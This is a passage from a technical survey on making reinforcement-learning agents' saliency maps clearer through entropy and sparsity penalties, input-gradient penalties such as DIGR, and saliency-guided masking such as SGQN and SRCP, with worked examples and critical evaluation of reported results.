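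*ChronoVision* (2026) still uses the entropy approach, to train a model that answers questions about images. The reward is 1 − H/ln N, where H is the entropy of the model's attention over N image regions, so more concentrated attention gets a higher reward. In driving, *AEGIS* (2025) uses entropy only to measure how scattered the attention is.

An entropy penalty can distinguish concentrated attention from spread-out attention when a penalty on the average weight cannot. On a 7 × 7 grid, a map with every weight at 0.1 and a map with five weights at 1 and the rest at 0 both average about 0.10, but only the second is clear. After normalisation, their entropies are 3.89 and 1.61.

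Islam and Huber's own tests show something similar in a trained agent. When they removed the action-prediction loss and kept the sparsity penalty, attention became diffuse instead of concentrating on the legs of a running cheetah, and returns fell substantially on both tasks they tried. The sharp maps in their full agent depended on both the action-prediction loss, which rewarded attention to the right places, and the sparsity penalty, which discouraged attention to too many. However, they judged the maps by eye and did not test whether the highlighted legs drove the agent's actions.

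## Penalising gradients on unimportant pixels

Entropy and sparsity penalties need an agent with an attention layer, but every network has a gradient map. The derivatives in this map depend on the network's weights, so training can change them. A clarity term can therefore penalise large derivatives at pixels that should not matter.

The main argument for this approach is that a noisy gradient map is often accurate, because the network reacts to tiny changes in the background. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) made this point about image classifiers in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. They warned that smoothing a map after training can hide the network's sensitivity to the background, and proposed training the network to lose that sensitivity. This would make the map less noisy, and computing it would still take only one backward pass.

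### Differentiating through the backward pass

A penalty on the gradient map requires the derivative of a derivative. Each training step works as follows:

1. A forward pass computes the output f from the image.
2. A backward pass computes ∂f/∂xᵢ for every pixel, and the software keeps a record of this calculation.
3. The penalty C combines these derivatives into one number.
4. A second backward pass runs through the whole record and gives ∂C/∂w for every weight w.
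5. The optimiser updates the weights using these derivatives together with those of the main loss.

Drucker and Le Cun introduced the technique in the early 1990s as double backpropagation, to help networks generalise. For example, let a single neuron compute f = v·max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) from pixels x₁ and x₂, with v = 2, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5. When w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive, the gradient map is (2, 1). If x₂ should not matter, the penalty is C = |v·w₂| = 1, with derivatives of 2 for w₂ and 0.5 for v. Training can lower C by shrinking w₂, which weakens only the link to x₂, or by shrinking v, which weakens the links to both pixels and is discouraged only by the main loss.

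The extra pass makes training slower. Ross and Doshi-Velez report that it slightly more than doubled the time per batch. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, avoid the second derivative by taking a small step h along the gradient's direction d and measuring how much the loss ℓ changes:

‖∇ℓ(x)‖² ≈ ((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h)²

They treat d as a constant, so two ordinary backward passes are enough. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their training time rose from 20 hours to about 33.

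The function max(0, ·) in the example, known as ReLU, causes another problem because its slope jumps from 0 to 1, and the second backward pass does not account for the jump. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, put a strong gradient penalty on an ImageNet classifier with ReLU, which then classified only 16.9% of ordinary images correctly. The same design with a smooth function in place of ReLU reached 60.3%. DeepMind's Atari network uses ReLU, so agents could have this problem too. But milder penalties can work. Finlay and Oberman trained ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and the weaker of two penalties raised the error rate from 4.4% to 6.5%.

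### Which pixels to penalise

Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised all pixels alike. With L_class as the usual classification loss, they minimised

L = L_class + λ·Σᵢ (∂L_class/∂xᵢ)²

They trained small networks on images of digits and letters. The gradients of the penalised networks looked smoother and easier to interpret, but the researchers supported this only with pictures. They also ran a pilot study in which 11 people looked at images that an attack had altered until a network misclassified them. For handwritten digits, the participants found the mistake reasonable in 41.8% of cases when the network had a gradient penalty and in 26.0% when it did not. The difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07), and the participants judged altered images rather than saliency maps.

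A uniform penalty does not suit an agent that needs to react strongly to a small ball. The alternative is to penalise only the gradients on pixels that should not matter. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez did this in an earlier paper by having experts mark those pixels. Ross's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), treats the two penalties separately, using the selective one to make a network decide for specific reasons and the uniform one to smooth its gradients. Marking pixels by hand is impractical for a game because the important objects move from frame to frame.

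### How DIGR works

Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, replaced the expert with a perturbation map. They call their method DIGR, and a year later they published an extended version in a journal as *Achieving efficient interpretability of reinforcement learning via policy distillation* (2023). Their reasoning was that perturbation maps are readable but slow to compute, while gradient maps are fast but noisy, so the first could teach the second. DIGR has five steps:

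1. Train an agent, the teacher, in the ordinary way. Xing and colleagues used PPO.
2. Collect frames from the teacher's play and store a perturbation map for each. The value at a pixel is the KL divergence between the teacher's action probabilities before and after a blur centred there. Dividing by the largest value in the map puts all values between 0 and 1.
3. Create a second network, the student, with random weights, and let it play.
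4. On the stored frames, penalise the student's gradient at every pixel where the teacher's perturbation map is at or below a threshold τ.
5. On frames from the student's own play, train it to give the same action probabilities as the teacher. This is policy distillation, and its purpose is to keep the penalty from changing how the agent behaves.

The complete loss is

L = E_stored[(1/N)·Σᵢ 1(Pᵢ ≤ τ)·Gᵢ] + α·E_played[KL(π_T ‖ π_S)]

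Here N is the number of pixels, P is the teacher's perturbation map, G is the student's gradient map, and π_T and π_S are the teacher's and student's action probabilities. The indicator 1(Pᵢ ≤ τ) equals 1 if Pᵢ ≤ τ and 0 otherwise. The threshold τ was 0.1 in the main experiments on all three tasks. The weight α was 0.01 in the journal version, although the preprint gives 1 for the driving task. To stop the two terms from counteracting each other, Xing and colleagues also used gradient surgery (PCGrad), which removes the conflicting part of each update.

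The student learns to play only by copying the teacher, so this penalty is added to a distillation loss, whereas the penalties on attention are added to a reward-based loss. Dividing the total loss by α gives L + λ·C, where L is the distillation loss, C is the penalty and λ = 1/α = 100.

Storing the perturbation maps in advance saves the time of recomputing them during training. In the driving task, each map took 0.97 seconds to compute, so the 2,500 stored maps took about 40 minutes. However, the stored frames come from the teacher's play, and the student may encounter different ones. Xing and colleagues rely on distillation to keep the student's frames similar to the teacher's.

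A four-pixel image illustrates how the penalty works. If its raw gradients are 5, 4, 2 and 3, dividing each by the largest gives the gradient map below.

| Pixel | Perturbation map of the teacher | Gradient map of the student | Contribution at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The penalty is (0.8 + 0.6)/4 = 0.35. The student can use pixel 3 without penalty because its reference value of 0.3 is above the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 would include that pixel in the penalty and raise it to 0.45.

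Because the map is divided by its largest gradient, halving all the student's gradients leaves the map and the penalty unchanged. The student therefore can't lower the penalty by becoming equally less sensitive to every pixel. But the penalty can also fall because the largest gradient grows. If the raw gradient at pixel 1 rises from 5 to 20 and the others do not change, the map becomes (1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.15) and the penalty drops to 0.0875, even though the student is exactly as sensitive to pixels 2 and 4 as before. Distillation limits this effect but does not prevent it, because it compares the two networks' outputs on whole frames, not their derivatives.

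The formula for the gradient map has another weakness. Before the division, the value at a pixel is

gᵢ = |Σₐ π(a)·∂π(a)/∂xᵢ|

where π(a) is the probability of action a. Suppose an agent gives "left" and "right" a probability of 0.45 each and "stay" 0.10. A pixel that shifts probability from right to left at a rate of 1 gets the value |0.45 − 0.45| = 0. A pixel that shifts it from "stay" to "left" at the same rate gets 0.35. The map can therefore leave out a pixel that decides between the two most likely moves. The penalty also misses any such dependence on a background pixel.

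### Results in a grid world, Breakout and driving

Xing and colleagues tested DIGR on three tasks. In the first, built with the MiniGrid toolkit, a red agent in a room of 8 × 8 tiles has to pick up a green object and ignore a blue and a yellow one. The second was Breakout, and in the third the agent steers a car along a motorway in CARLA, a driving simulator. The teachers solved the grid task every time, averaged 320 points in Breakout and drove smoothly. According to the learning curves, the students came close to their teachers' performance on all three.

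Xing and colleagues tested the saliency maps numerically only on the grid task. They counted the agent and the green object as important and the empty tiles as unimportant. They left out the walls and the other two objects, whose influence they considered uncertain. The table shows averages per map over 10,000 frames. All rows except the last describe the teacher.

| Map | Saliency on important objects | Saliency on empty tiles | AUC |
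|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 56.04 | 278.10 | 0.840 |
| Grad-CAM | 43.12 | 364.97 | 0.686 |
| Guided backpropagation | 82.84 | 35.67 | 0.993 |
| Blur perturbation | 86.11 | 77.81 | 0.989 |
| SARFA | 58.40 | 42.17 | 0.895 |
| Plain gradient of the DIGR student | 72.52 | 0.00 | 0.997 |

The student's gradient maps had no measurable saliency left on the empty tiles. They were cleaner there than the perturbation maps used to train them, probably because the penalty pushes saliency towards zero even where the perturbation map is only faint. But they also had 16% less saliency on the important objects than the perturbation maps.

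DIGR raises the AUC considerably, from 0.840 to 0.997, but guided backpropagation already reached 0.993 on the unchanged teacher without further training. DIGR improves on guided backpropagation mainly by leaving less saliency on empty tiles. Since DIGR penalises the gradients of most of those pixels, low saliency there shows that the training worked, but not that the map explains the decision better.

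The evidence from Breakout and CARLA consists of example pictures. The students' maps were bright mainly on the ball and paddle in Breakout, and on nearby cars and in one case the kerb in CARLA. The teacher's gradient maps in CARLA looked almost the same on every frame, with a bright area in the middle. Neither the perturbation maps nor the student's maps marked the agent's own car, which Xing and colleagues attribute to its fixed position on the screen.

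Speed is a clearer advantage in driving. The camera delivers a frame every 0.05 seconds. A perturbation map takes 0.97 seconds to compute, so about 19 more frames arrive before it is ready, and its highlights lag behind the cars they mark. The student's gradient map takes 0.0021 seconds, which is fast enough to produce one for every frame. The speed would matter to someone supervising a car as it drives, but much less to someone studying recorded games.

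### Errors inherited from the perturbation map

DIGR assumes that the teacher's perturbation map correctly shows which pixels matter. Huber and colleagues found that no perturbation method they tested on Atari agents did consistently well, so the student will sometimes learn from a wrong map. If the map marks a pixel that does not matter, the only effect is that the student avoids a penalty there, but if it misses a pixel that does matter, the penalty discourages the student from using information that the teacher used.

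Blurring is likely to cause errors of the second kind on plain surfaces. A blur does not change a patch of uniform colour, so the map stays dark there even if the agent checks whether the patch is empty. In the grid task, an agent might do this to find a free path. A blur can therefore reveal hardly any influence from empty tiles unless an object is nearby, and the numerical test counts these same tiles as unimportant.

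A high threshold can also hide something the agent needs. Xing and colleagues trained Breakout students with thresholds of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. As the threshold rose, the average saliency fell, but the structure of the maps changed little. At 0.9, the penalty covered the whole paddle, and the map became fainter there. This is misleading, because a Breakout agent cannot play well without knowing where its paddle is. Xing and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to the choice of threshold, which seems fair for values up to 0.7. They also trained a student with five convolutional layers instead of three, and its maps were similar but showed finer detail.

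They did not test whether people understand an agent better with these maps. A student's map also describes only the student. The teacher may still react to the empty tiles, so anyone who wants to use the clean maps as explanations has to let the student drive or play instead of the teacher.

### Robustness to attack

An adversarial attack changes an image very slightly in order to change a network's output. If it may alter each pixel by at most ε, the largest change it can cause is approximately

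ε·Σᵢ |∂f/∂xᵢ|

The sum is the total brightness of the gradient map before any rescaling. With the raw gradients 5, 4, 2 and 3 from the four-pixel example and ε = 0.01, the output can change by up to 0.14. Removing the gradients at the two unimportant pixels halves this to 0.07. On a real frame, thousands of background pixels contribute to the sum, so even faint noise in the map can let an attacker change the output a lot. A penalty that cleans the map may therefore also protect the agent.

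Xing and colleagues attacked their agents in the grid and driving tasks with four methods. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by ε in the direction its derivative indicates. The students withstood all four attacks much better than the teachers did. Because distillation alone might have caused this, the researchers also trained students without the gradient penalty. These were only slightly more robust than the teachers, so most of the improvement came from the penalty. The result also suggests that the students did not lower the penalty only by enlarging their largest gradient, since that should not have made them harder to attack.

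This inference is not certain, because all four methods use gradients to find their attacks. A network can have tiny gradients at an image even though a slightly larger change to the image would alter its output a lot. The function f = 10·max(0, x − 0.5) has a slope of zero at x = 0.49, but its value rises from 0 to 1 by x = 0.6. Ross and Doshi-Velez saw this in classifiers trained with defensive distillation, which was meant to protect them. The gradients had vanished, so the attack left the images unchanged and appeared to fail, but images altered to fool other networks fooled these classifiers too. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it is as much a problem for explanation as for security, because the gradient map is dark at pixels that matter.

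Finlay and Oberman checked for gradient masking by including attacks that do not rely on gradients, and their classifiers remained robust. On CIFAR-10, attacks that changed each pixel by up to 2/255 raised the error rate to 70.8% for an ordinary network and 18.5% for one trained with a strong gradient penalty. The penalty also raised the error rate on unaltered images from 4.4% to 9.0%. Nobody appears to have repeated this check on DIGR agents.

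Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, also makes gradients cleaner, even though its loss has no gradient term. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured how closely saliency maps of ImageNet classifiers followed the edges in the image. The correlation was −0.45 for an ordinary network and +0.56 after either adversarial training or a gradient penalty. They then trained a network to align its gradients with the edges, without penalising the gradients' size. It classified 35.0% of attacked images correctly, compared with 0% for the ordinary network, 51.6% for the gradient penalty and 56.2% for adversarial training. Alignment with edges therefore seems to be a partial cause of robustness as well as a by-product of it.

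For an agent, however, a map that follows edges could be clear without being useful. In Breakout, it would outline every brick, the side walls and the score as well as the ball. Adversarial training and uniform penalties give the network no information about which edges matter for its next move. DIGR gets that information, along with any errors in it, from the perturbation map.

### Gradient penalties in recent agents

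Recent work on agents uses gradient penalties mostly to make robots move smoothly. *DAMP* (2026) trains a humanoid robot to walk with PPO and adds the loss

E[‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖²]

where s is the robot's observation and a the action it took. A low value means that similar observations lead to similar actions, so the robot does not jerk. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that earlier humanoid controllers with such penalties mainly aimed to reduce oscillations. The penalty is only one of several tools for this purpose. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) and *POISE* (2026) also list methods that build the limit into the network or compare the actions chosen in neighbouring states.

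The formula in *DAMP* would avoid one weakness of DIGR. For the agent that is undecided between left and right, the pixel that shifts probability between the two would add 1²/0.45 + 1²/0.45 = 4.4 to the average, whereas DIGR's formula gives 0. A selective version could apply the *DAMP* formula only to pixels below the threshold. The current *DAMP* penalty applies equally to all inputs, and walking robots typically observe joint angles and velocities rather than images.

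Work on protecting agents from attacks has moved away from penalising gradients. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) describes an added loss term as a standard defence, but says the main methods limit how far the action probabilities can move under any permitted change to the input. Such a limit covers the jump in the masking example, which a gradient penalty misses. No study seems to have scored the saliency maps of agents trained with these defences, with smoothness penalties or on attacked images, so the evidence linking robustness to clean maps comes from image classifiers and DIGR's own experiments.

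Andam and colleagues also adjust the penalty weight λ instead of fixing it in advance. They choose a minimum level of performance under attack, raise λ when the agent falls below it and lower λ when the agent exceeds it. The same method could set the weight of clarity terms. For a gradient penalty, the target could be a maximum amount of saliency on unimportant pixels, and λ would fall once saliency dropped below that maximum.

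## Making the agent depend only on the pixels its map marks

Some researchers treat sensitivity to the background as a fault in the agent, whereas DIGR treats it mainly as a fault in the map. They reason that an agent that uses the background will play worse when the background changes. They therefore hide everything that the saliency map leaves dark, run the network again and penalise it if its output changes. If this works, the agent has a cleaner map and also copes better with new scenes.

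Training on this loss also gives a reason to trust the map, because it pushes the agent towards passing an insertion test. A map that is wrong at first can become right because the agent changes which pixels it uses. Some researchers take the mask from people or another model, or fit it to an agent with fixed weights, but the methods below take it from the agent's own gradients while the agent learns.

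### Saliency-guided training of classifiers

The technique comes from supervised learning, where networks learn from labelled examples. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, used it on images, text and time series. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to every value in the input x.
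2. Replace the k values with the lowest gradients to get a masked input x̃. In images and time series, random values take their place. In text, the previous important word does.
3. Run the network on x̃ and penalise any difference between the two outputs.

The loss is

L = L_class + λ·KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃))

where f gives the class probabilities. A penalty weight of λ = 1 worked in all their experiments, but k depends on the data. It has to be large for handwritten digits, since most pixels in those images are empty. The method doubles the memory needed for each batch and slows training. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary run took 118 passes through the data at 24 seconds each, or about 47 minutes. The new method took 124 passes at 75 seconds each, or about two and a half hours.

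Ismail and colleagues measured the quality of their maps, which few later papers on agents do. In a deletion test on handwritten digits, saliency-guided training made accuracy fall faster for every saliency method they tried. They ran this test only on digits, where black is known to be an uninformative filler, and argued that deletion tests can mislead when no such filler is known.

For text, they used two scores. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted probability when the marked words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the marked words remain, so lower is better. On film reviews, the new method raised comprehensiveness from 0.200 to 0.240 and lowered sufficiency from 0.042 to 0.013. The comprehensiveness gain is the more independent evidence, because the training loss already rewards a network for giving the same answer from the marked words alone.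 On two other sets of texts, sufficiency barely improved, and randomly chosen words still scored better on it than the words with the highest gradients.

The clearest test used synthetic time series in which the researchers had planted the informative values. They measured how precisely each map marked these values, compared with random guessing. With a convolutional network, precision improved for all six saliency methods, and the plain gradient's margin over chance rose from 0.106 to 0.168. With a transformer, a network built from attention layers, precision fell for five of the six. Most agents that play from images use convolutional layers, so the improvement may carry over to them, but the transformer results suggest that the method may not help agents with other designs.

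### How SGQN works

Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, brought the idea to agents. Their method, SGQN, suits any agent that learns Q-values. They built it on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions such as the forces on a robot's joints. In SAC, one network, the critic, estimates Q-values, and another, the actor, learns to choose actions with high Q-values. The steps are:

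1. An encoder turns three stacked frames s into features, and the critic computes Q(s, a) for an action a.
2. Guided backpropagation from this Q-value gives a saliency map.
3. The mask m is 1 for the brightest pixels and 0 for the rest. It keeps 5% of the pixels in three of the five main tasks, which is about 353 on an 84 × 84 frame. It keeps 2% in the other two, where the moving parts are smaller.
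4. Multiplying the frames by the mask turns everything else black. The critic computes a second Q-value from the result, and the squared difference between the two Q-values is the penalty.
5. At every second training step, the method blends a random photograph into the original frames. The encoder processes these altered frames s′, and a decoder tries to predict the original mask from the features and the action.

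Steps 3 and 4 add a consistency loss to the critic's usual loss L_Q:

L_critic = L_Q + λ·E[(Q(s, a) − Q(s⊙m, a))²]

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each pixel by its mask value. If the Q-value is 5.0 for the full image and 4.2 for the masked one, the penalty is λ(5.0 − 4.2)² = 0.64λ.

Step 5 has its own loss, which trains the encoder and the decoder D:

L_pred = E[BCE(D(f(s′), a), m)]

Here f is the encoder and BCE is the binary cross-entropy. For a pixel inside the mask, the BCE is −ln p, where p is the decoder's estimate of the probability that the mask includes that pixel. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 1.61 when p is 0.2. For a pixel outside the mask, the loss is −ln(1 − p). To keep the loss low, the encoder has to preserve the information about which pixels matter even when a photograph partly covers the scene.

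A critic with three input pixels shows how the consistency loss changes the weights. Let Q = 6x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃, with x₁ = 0.7, x₂ = 0.8 and x₃ = 0, where 0 is black. The full Q-value is 5.0. The gradients are 6, 1 and 2, so a mask that keeps only the pixel with the largest gradient keeps x₁, and the masked Q-value is 4.2. The missing 0.8 comes from x₂. The derivative of the penalty is 1.28λ for the weight on x₂ and zero for the others, so the penalty shrinks only that weight.

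The loss also fails to penalise the gradient of x₃ in this example, even though that gradient is 2, larger than the gradient of x₂. This is because x₃ is already black, so blacking it out doesn't change Q. The consistency loss could therefore leave much of the speckle in the gradient map of an Atari game with a black background. With the random values that Ismail and colleagues use, the loss would penalise such gradients, since replacing x₃ with 0.5, for example, changes Q by 1.

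Random values would also help against gradient masking. If f = 10·max(0, x − 0.5) and x = 0.49, blacking out x leaves f at zero, while replacing x with 0.9 raises f to 4. In general, masking pixels tests larger changes than a gradient does, but only the changes that the filler produces.

Neither loss needs second derivatives, because training treats the mask as fixed. Bertoin and colleagues report about 5 hours per run for SAC both with and without the consistency loss. Adding the prediction loss raises this to about 15 hours, the same as for the two strongest rival methods. Bertoin and colleagues don't include λ in their list of settings or report an experiment that varies it, so their results don't show how strong the consistency loss has to be or when it starts to reduce reward.

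### Results on unfamiliar backgrounds

The main test was the DeepMind Control Generalization Benchmark, a set of simulated movement tasks. Bertoin and colleagues trained agents on five tasks for 500,000 steps in front of the same plain background. They tested the agents without further training on two altered versions of the tasks. The easy version replaces the background with a video, and the hard version also replaces the ground and the shadows. The table compares SGQN with SVEA, which trains the critic on altered copies of the frames and was the best rival on the hard version. The scores are averages of five runs.

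| Task | SVEA, easy | SGQN, easy | SVEA, hard | SGQN, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 828 | 910 | 385 | 739 |
| Walker, stand | 966 | 955 | 747 | 851 |
| Ball in cup | 908 | 950 | 498 | 782 |
| Cartpole | 753 | 761 | 401 | 544 |
| Finger, spin | 723 | 956 | 307 | 822 |
| Average | 836 | 906 | 468 | 748 |

SGQN leads by a modest margin on the easy version and a large one on the hard version. From easy to hard, SVEA's score falls by 44% and SGQN's by 17%. An agent can use the ground and its own shadow to judge its position, and losing them lowers its score only if it relied on them. The results therefore fit the claim that SGQN agents rely mainly on the body they control.

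Two tasks with a simulated robot arm gave mixed results. In the first, the arm has to reach a red disc on a table. Across three test scenes with new colours and textures, SGQN averaged 24.9, and the best rival averaged −6.1. In the second, the arm has to put a peg into a box. SGQN again had the best average, 64.4 against the best rival's 38.6, but in one of the three scenes it scored −72.0, the worst of the four methods. Bertoin and colleagues say that this scene's colours and textures seem especially difficult and need further study. Masking did not prevent this failure, and it is not known whether the agent's map marked the wrong pixels or the agent misread the right ones.

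These benchmarks suit the argument because their test scenes differ from the training scene in ways that do not affect the task. An ordinary Atari game looks the same in training and testing, so an agent can use a detail of the background without losing points.

### What each loss contributes

Bertoin and colleagues also trained agents with only one of the two losses. The table gives averages over the five tasks.

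| Agent | Training scene | Easy videos | Hard videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| SAC with consistency loss | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| SAC with prediction loss | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| Both losses (SGQN) | 938 | 906 | 747 |

In the training scene, SGQN gets the full benefit from the prediction loss alone, and adding the consistency loss only changes the score from 940 to 938. On hard videos, which are unfamiliar to the agent, adding it nearly doubles the score, from 375 to 747.

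The two losses together also improve scores by more than the sum of their separate gains. On hard videos, the consistency loss alone adds 236 points to SAC and the prediction loss alone adds 249, but the two together add 621. The interaction is strongest in Ball in cup, where the agents with one loss score 190 and 203 and the agent with both scores 782. Bertoin and colleagues explain that the consistency loss sharpens the maps, sharper maps give the decoder better targets, and the improved features in turn lead to better maps.

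The agent with only the consistency loss gives the cleanest evidence that ignoring pixels helps, because it never trains on altered images. Some of its gain on hard videos comes from playing better in general, and dividing each hard score by the training score helps account for this. SAC keeps 23% of its training score on hard videos. The consistency loss raises this to 46%, the prediction loss to 40% and both together to 80%. By this measure, the consistency loss protects an agent from new backgrounds slightly better than the prediction loss does.

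The prediction loss is weaker evidence for the value of saliency maps, because it brings altered images into training, which is known to help agents with new backgrounds. SODA also trains the encoder on images blended with photographs, but its target is the network's own features for the original image. It averaged 836 on easy videos and 430 on hard ones, slightly better than the 789 and 375 of the agent with only the prediction loss. A saliency mask therefore seems to work as a training target, but no better than SODA's features. But simply combining two methods that use altered images does not explain SGQN's results. Bertoin and colleagues trained agents with SVEA and SODA together, and these averaged only 401 on hard videos.

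### When the early maps are wrong

The mask comes from the agent's own gradients from the first training step, when the network knows nothing about the task. Bertoin and colleagues write that the consistency loss relies on the early maps being reasonably good. In an appendix, however, they argue that training can succeed even if the maps start out wrong:

- The gradients of an untrained network are close to random, so the mask keeps pixels scattered over the whole image.
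- Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a random sample is usually enough to estimate the Q-value.
- The critic's usual loss still requires accurate Q-values, so the consistency loss mainly chooses between networks that predict reward equally well.

The second step of the argument depends on the size of the objects. If a mask keeps a random 5% of the pixels, an object of 50 pixels has a 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, chance of disappearing completely. For an object of four pixels, such as a small ball in an Atari game, the chance is 81%, or 92% if the mask keeps only 2% of the pixels. During this phase, the consistency loss would often push the critic to give the same Q-value with and without the ball. The critic's usual loss pushes the other way, and the outcome depends on λ. The simulated bodies in the benchmark are much larger than such a ball, so the experiments do not show what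 would happen with objects this small.

A consistently wrong mask is a more serious problem than a random one. If the agent has learned to use a mark on the floor that happens to coincide with high reward, the mark has large gradients, so it enters the mask and stays visible in both images. The consistency loss then does not discourage the agent from using the mark, but does discourage it from using anything outside the mask, including an object that would have been a better guide. The usual loss does not correct the error as long as the mark predicts reward in the training scene. The photographs in the prediction step may help, because a partly covered mark is harder to locate.

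Guided backpropagation can cause a consistent error. It discards negative signals, so an object that lowers an action's Q-value may stay dark on the map. If an approaching enemy lowers the Q-value of standing still, the mask could hide the enemy, and the loss would then penalise the critic for reacting to it. The benchmark tasks involve balance, movement and catching a ball, with no enemies, so they would hardly reveal this fault.

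The ablation gives some indirect evidence that bad early maps do not prevent agents from learning. Agents with only the consistency loss also started from random maps, and they still beat SAC on average in every setting. But their results varied widely. In Ball in cup, they averaged 755 in the training scene with a standard deviation of 261, while SGQN averaged 971 with a standard deviation of 7. Some runs may have settled on poor masks, but SAC's runs varied even more on this task. Bertoin and colleagues did not test directly whether an agent recovers when it starts from deliberately wrong maps.

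The share of pixels in the mask can also affect the score. Raising it from 2% to 5% lowered the score on hard videos from 569 to 457 in Cartpole but hardly changed it in Ball in cup. SGQN's developers chose the share by looking at masks for different values, so their own idea of what the agent should look at influenced the training. They expect that SGQN might do poorly in a task where every pixel is needed to estimate the Q-value, though they consider such tasks unrealistic.

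### Evidence about the maps themselves

Bertoin and colleagues support their claim of sharper maps only with pictures, in both the main text and the appendices. In these pictures, SGQN's highlights fall on the simulated body, while those of other agents also fall on the background. One set compares SGQN with and without the consistency loss, and the maps are sharper with it. They report no entropy, insertion or deletion scores, and they don't measure how much saliency falls on the background.

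The main comparison between agents uses black-and-white maps with the same share of pixels marked for every agent. These maps show where the strongest gradients are but not how strong the rest are, so an agent with faint noise everywhere can have the same map as an agent with none. The difference between the full and masked Q-values on unfamiliar frames would have been a better test, because it would have shown how far each agent relies on its marked pixels, and the numbers needed to calculate it were already available.

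They also drew maps with two methods that SGQN had not used in training, since a map may look good simply because training optimised that kind of map. One method combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, and the other covers parts of the image and measures the effect. These maps also mostly highlighted the simulated body. This makes it less likely that training only improved how one kind of map looks, but the evidence is only a few pictures from two tasks.

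A low consistency loss does not guarantee that the agent ignores the hidden pixels, because the mask depends on the full image and its shape can carry information about what it hides. Suppose the Q-value depends on a lamp in the background, and the map marks the robot's left arm when the lamp is on and its right arm when it is off. The critic could infer the lamp's state from the arm that remains visible and give the masked image the same Q-value as the full one. The consistency loss would be zero, but the agent would still depend on the lamp. Changing the background while keeping the mask fixed would test for this, and the tests with videos do so in part. SGQN's good scores on them suggest that such dependence was limited.

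SGQN also has a built-in map, because the decoder predicts the mask as the agent acts. Bertoin and colleagues present this as a way to explain decisions without extra passes through the network. It takes less computation than perturbation maps. But unlike the weights of an attention layer, the decoder's output has no effect on the action, so the map can be wrong without changing what the agent does. The predicted and actual maps look similar in the paper's pictures, but the paper gives no error rate.

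### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, applied masks to agents that first learn without reward. Their method, SRCP, trains on recorded frames and actions. It later uses a small set of examples with rewards to work out how to perform a new task without further training.

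SRCP computes the gradient of a Q-value and masks all but the top-ranked pixels, much as SGQN does. However, it does not compare the Q-values of the full and masked frames. It trains the encoder on two predictions instead. One network predicts the features of the next frame from the current features and the action. The other predicts the action from the current and next features. The encoder has to support both predictions from full frames and from masked frames:

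L = L_full + λ·L_masked

Each term is the sum of the two prediction errors. (The paper writes β for λ.) This loss encourages the encoder to find useful information in the marked pixels, but it does not penalise the Q-value for also depending on other pixels. A clear map is therefore less closely tied to the pixels the agent uses than in SGQN.

Sun and colleagues tested SRCP on 16 tasks with four kinds of simulated body. Its average score was higher than the next best method's with three of them: 453 against 401 with a two-legged walker, 355 against 266 with a four-legged robot and 543 against 454 with a running cheetah. With a robot arm, the scores were almost equal, at 41 and 40. SRCP also uses a new kind of policy, so the masks are not the only reason for these gains.

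Their test of different penalty weights isolates the effect of the masks better. On the walker tasks, in one of the four sets of recordings, the average scores were:

| Weight λ of the masked predictions | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 341 |
| 0.2 | 373 |
| 0.5 | 439 |
| 1 | 396 |

With λ = 0, the encoder still learns from both predictions but only on full frames. The agent then scores 341, about the same as the 345 it scores without any of this training, so the masked frames seem to account for the whole improvement on these tasks. With the cheetah, removing the module lowered the score only from 602 to 600.

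Raising λ from 0.5 to 1 lowered the score by about 10%. Sun and colleagues suggest that focusing too much on the marked regions makes the encoder miss other clues about how the scene changes. So clarity and performance may rise together only up to a point. The experiment cannot confirm this for clarity, because they report the returns for each weight but not how sharp or accurate the maps were. In the main text, they support their claim of better focus with pictures from two kinds of body.

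*Localizing state space for visual reinforcement learning in noisy environments* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) more directly limits what the agent sees, using a hard attention module that selects part of the input. However, the sparse attention of Horsch and colleagues did better than masking the input, so hiding parts of the image may not be the best way to improve generalisation.

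## Training the agent to look where people look

SGQN and similar methods take the mask from the agent's own gradients, so if the agent has learned to rely on a misleading detail, the mask keeps that detail. Human supervision can correct this by adding a person's knowledge of the task to the loss. For example, the designer of a driving agent knows that the traffic light matters and the dashboard does not, even when the training data are equally consistent with relying on either. The resulting clarity term is specific to one task and directly targets plausibility, the agreement between a map and human judgement.

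Most of this work is on imitation learning, in which a network learns to predict an expert's actions from recordings. This is partly because the recordings can include the expert's eye movements. An agent that learns from reward reaches screens that no person has looked at, so it needs either a second network to predict gaze or a person to mark frames during training.

### Marking what should not matter

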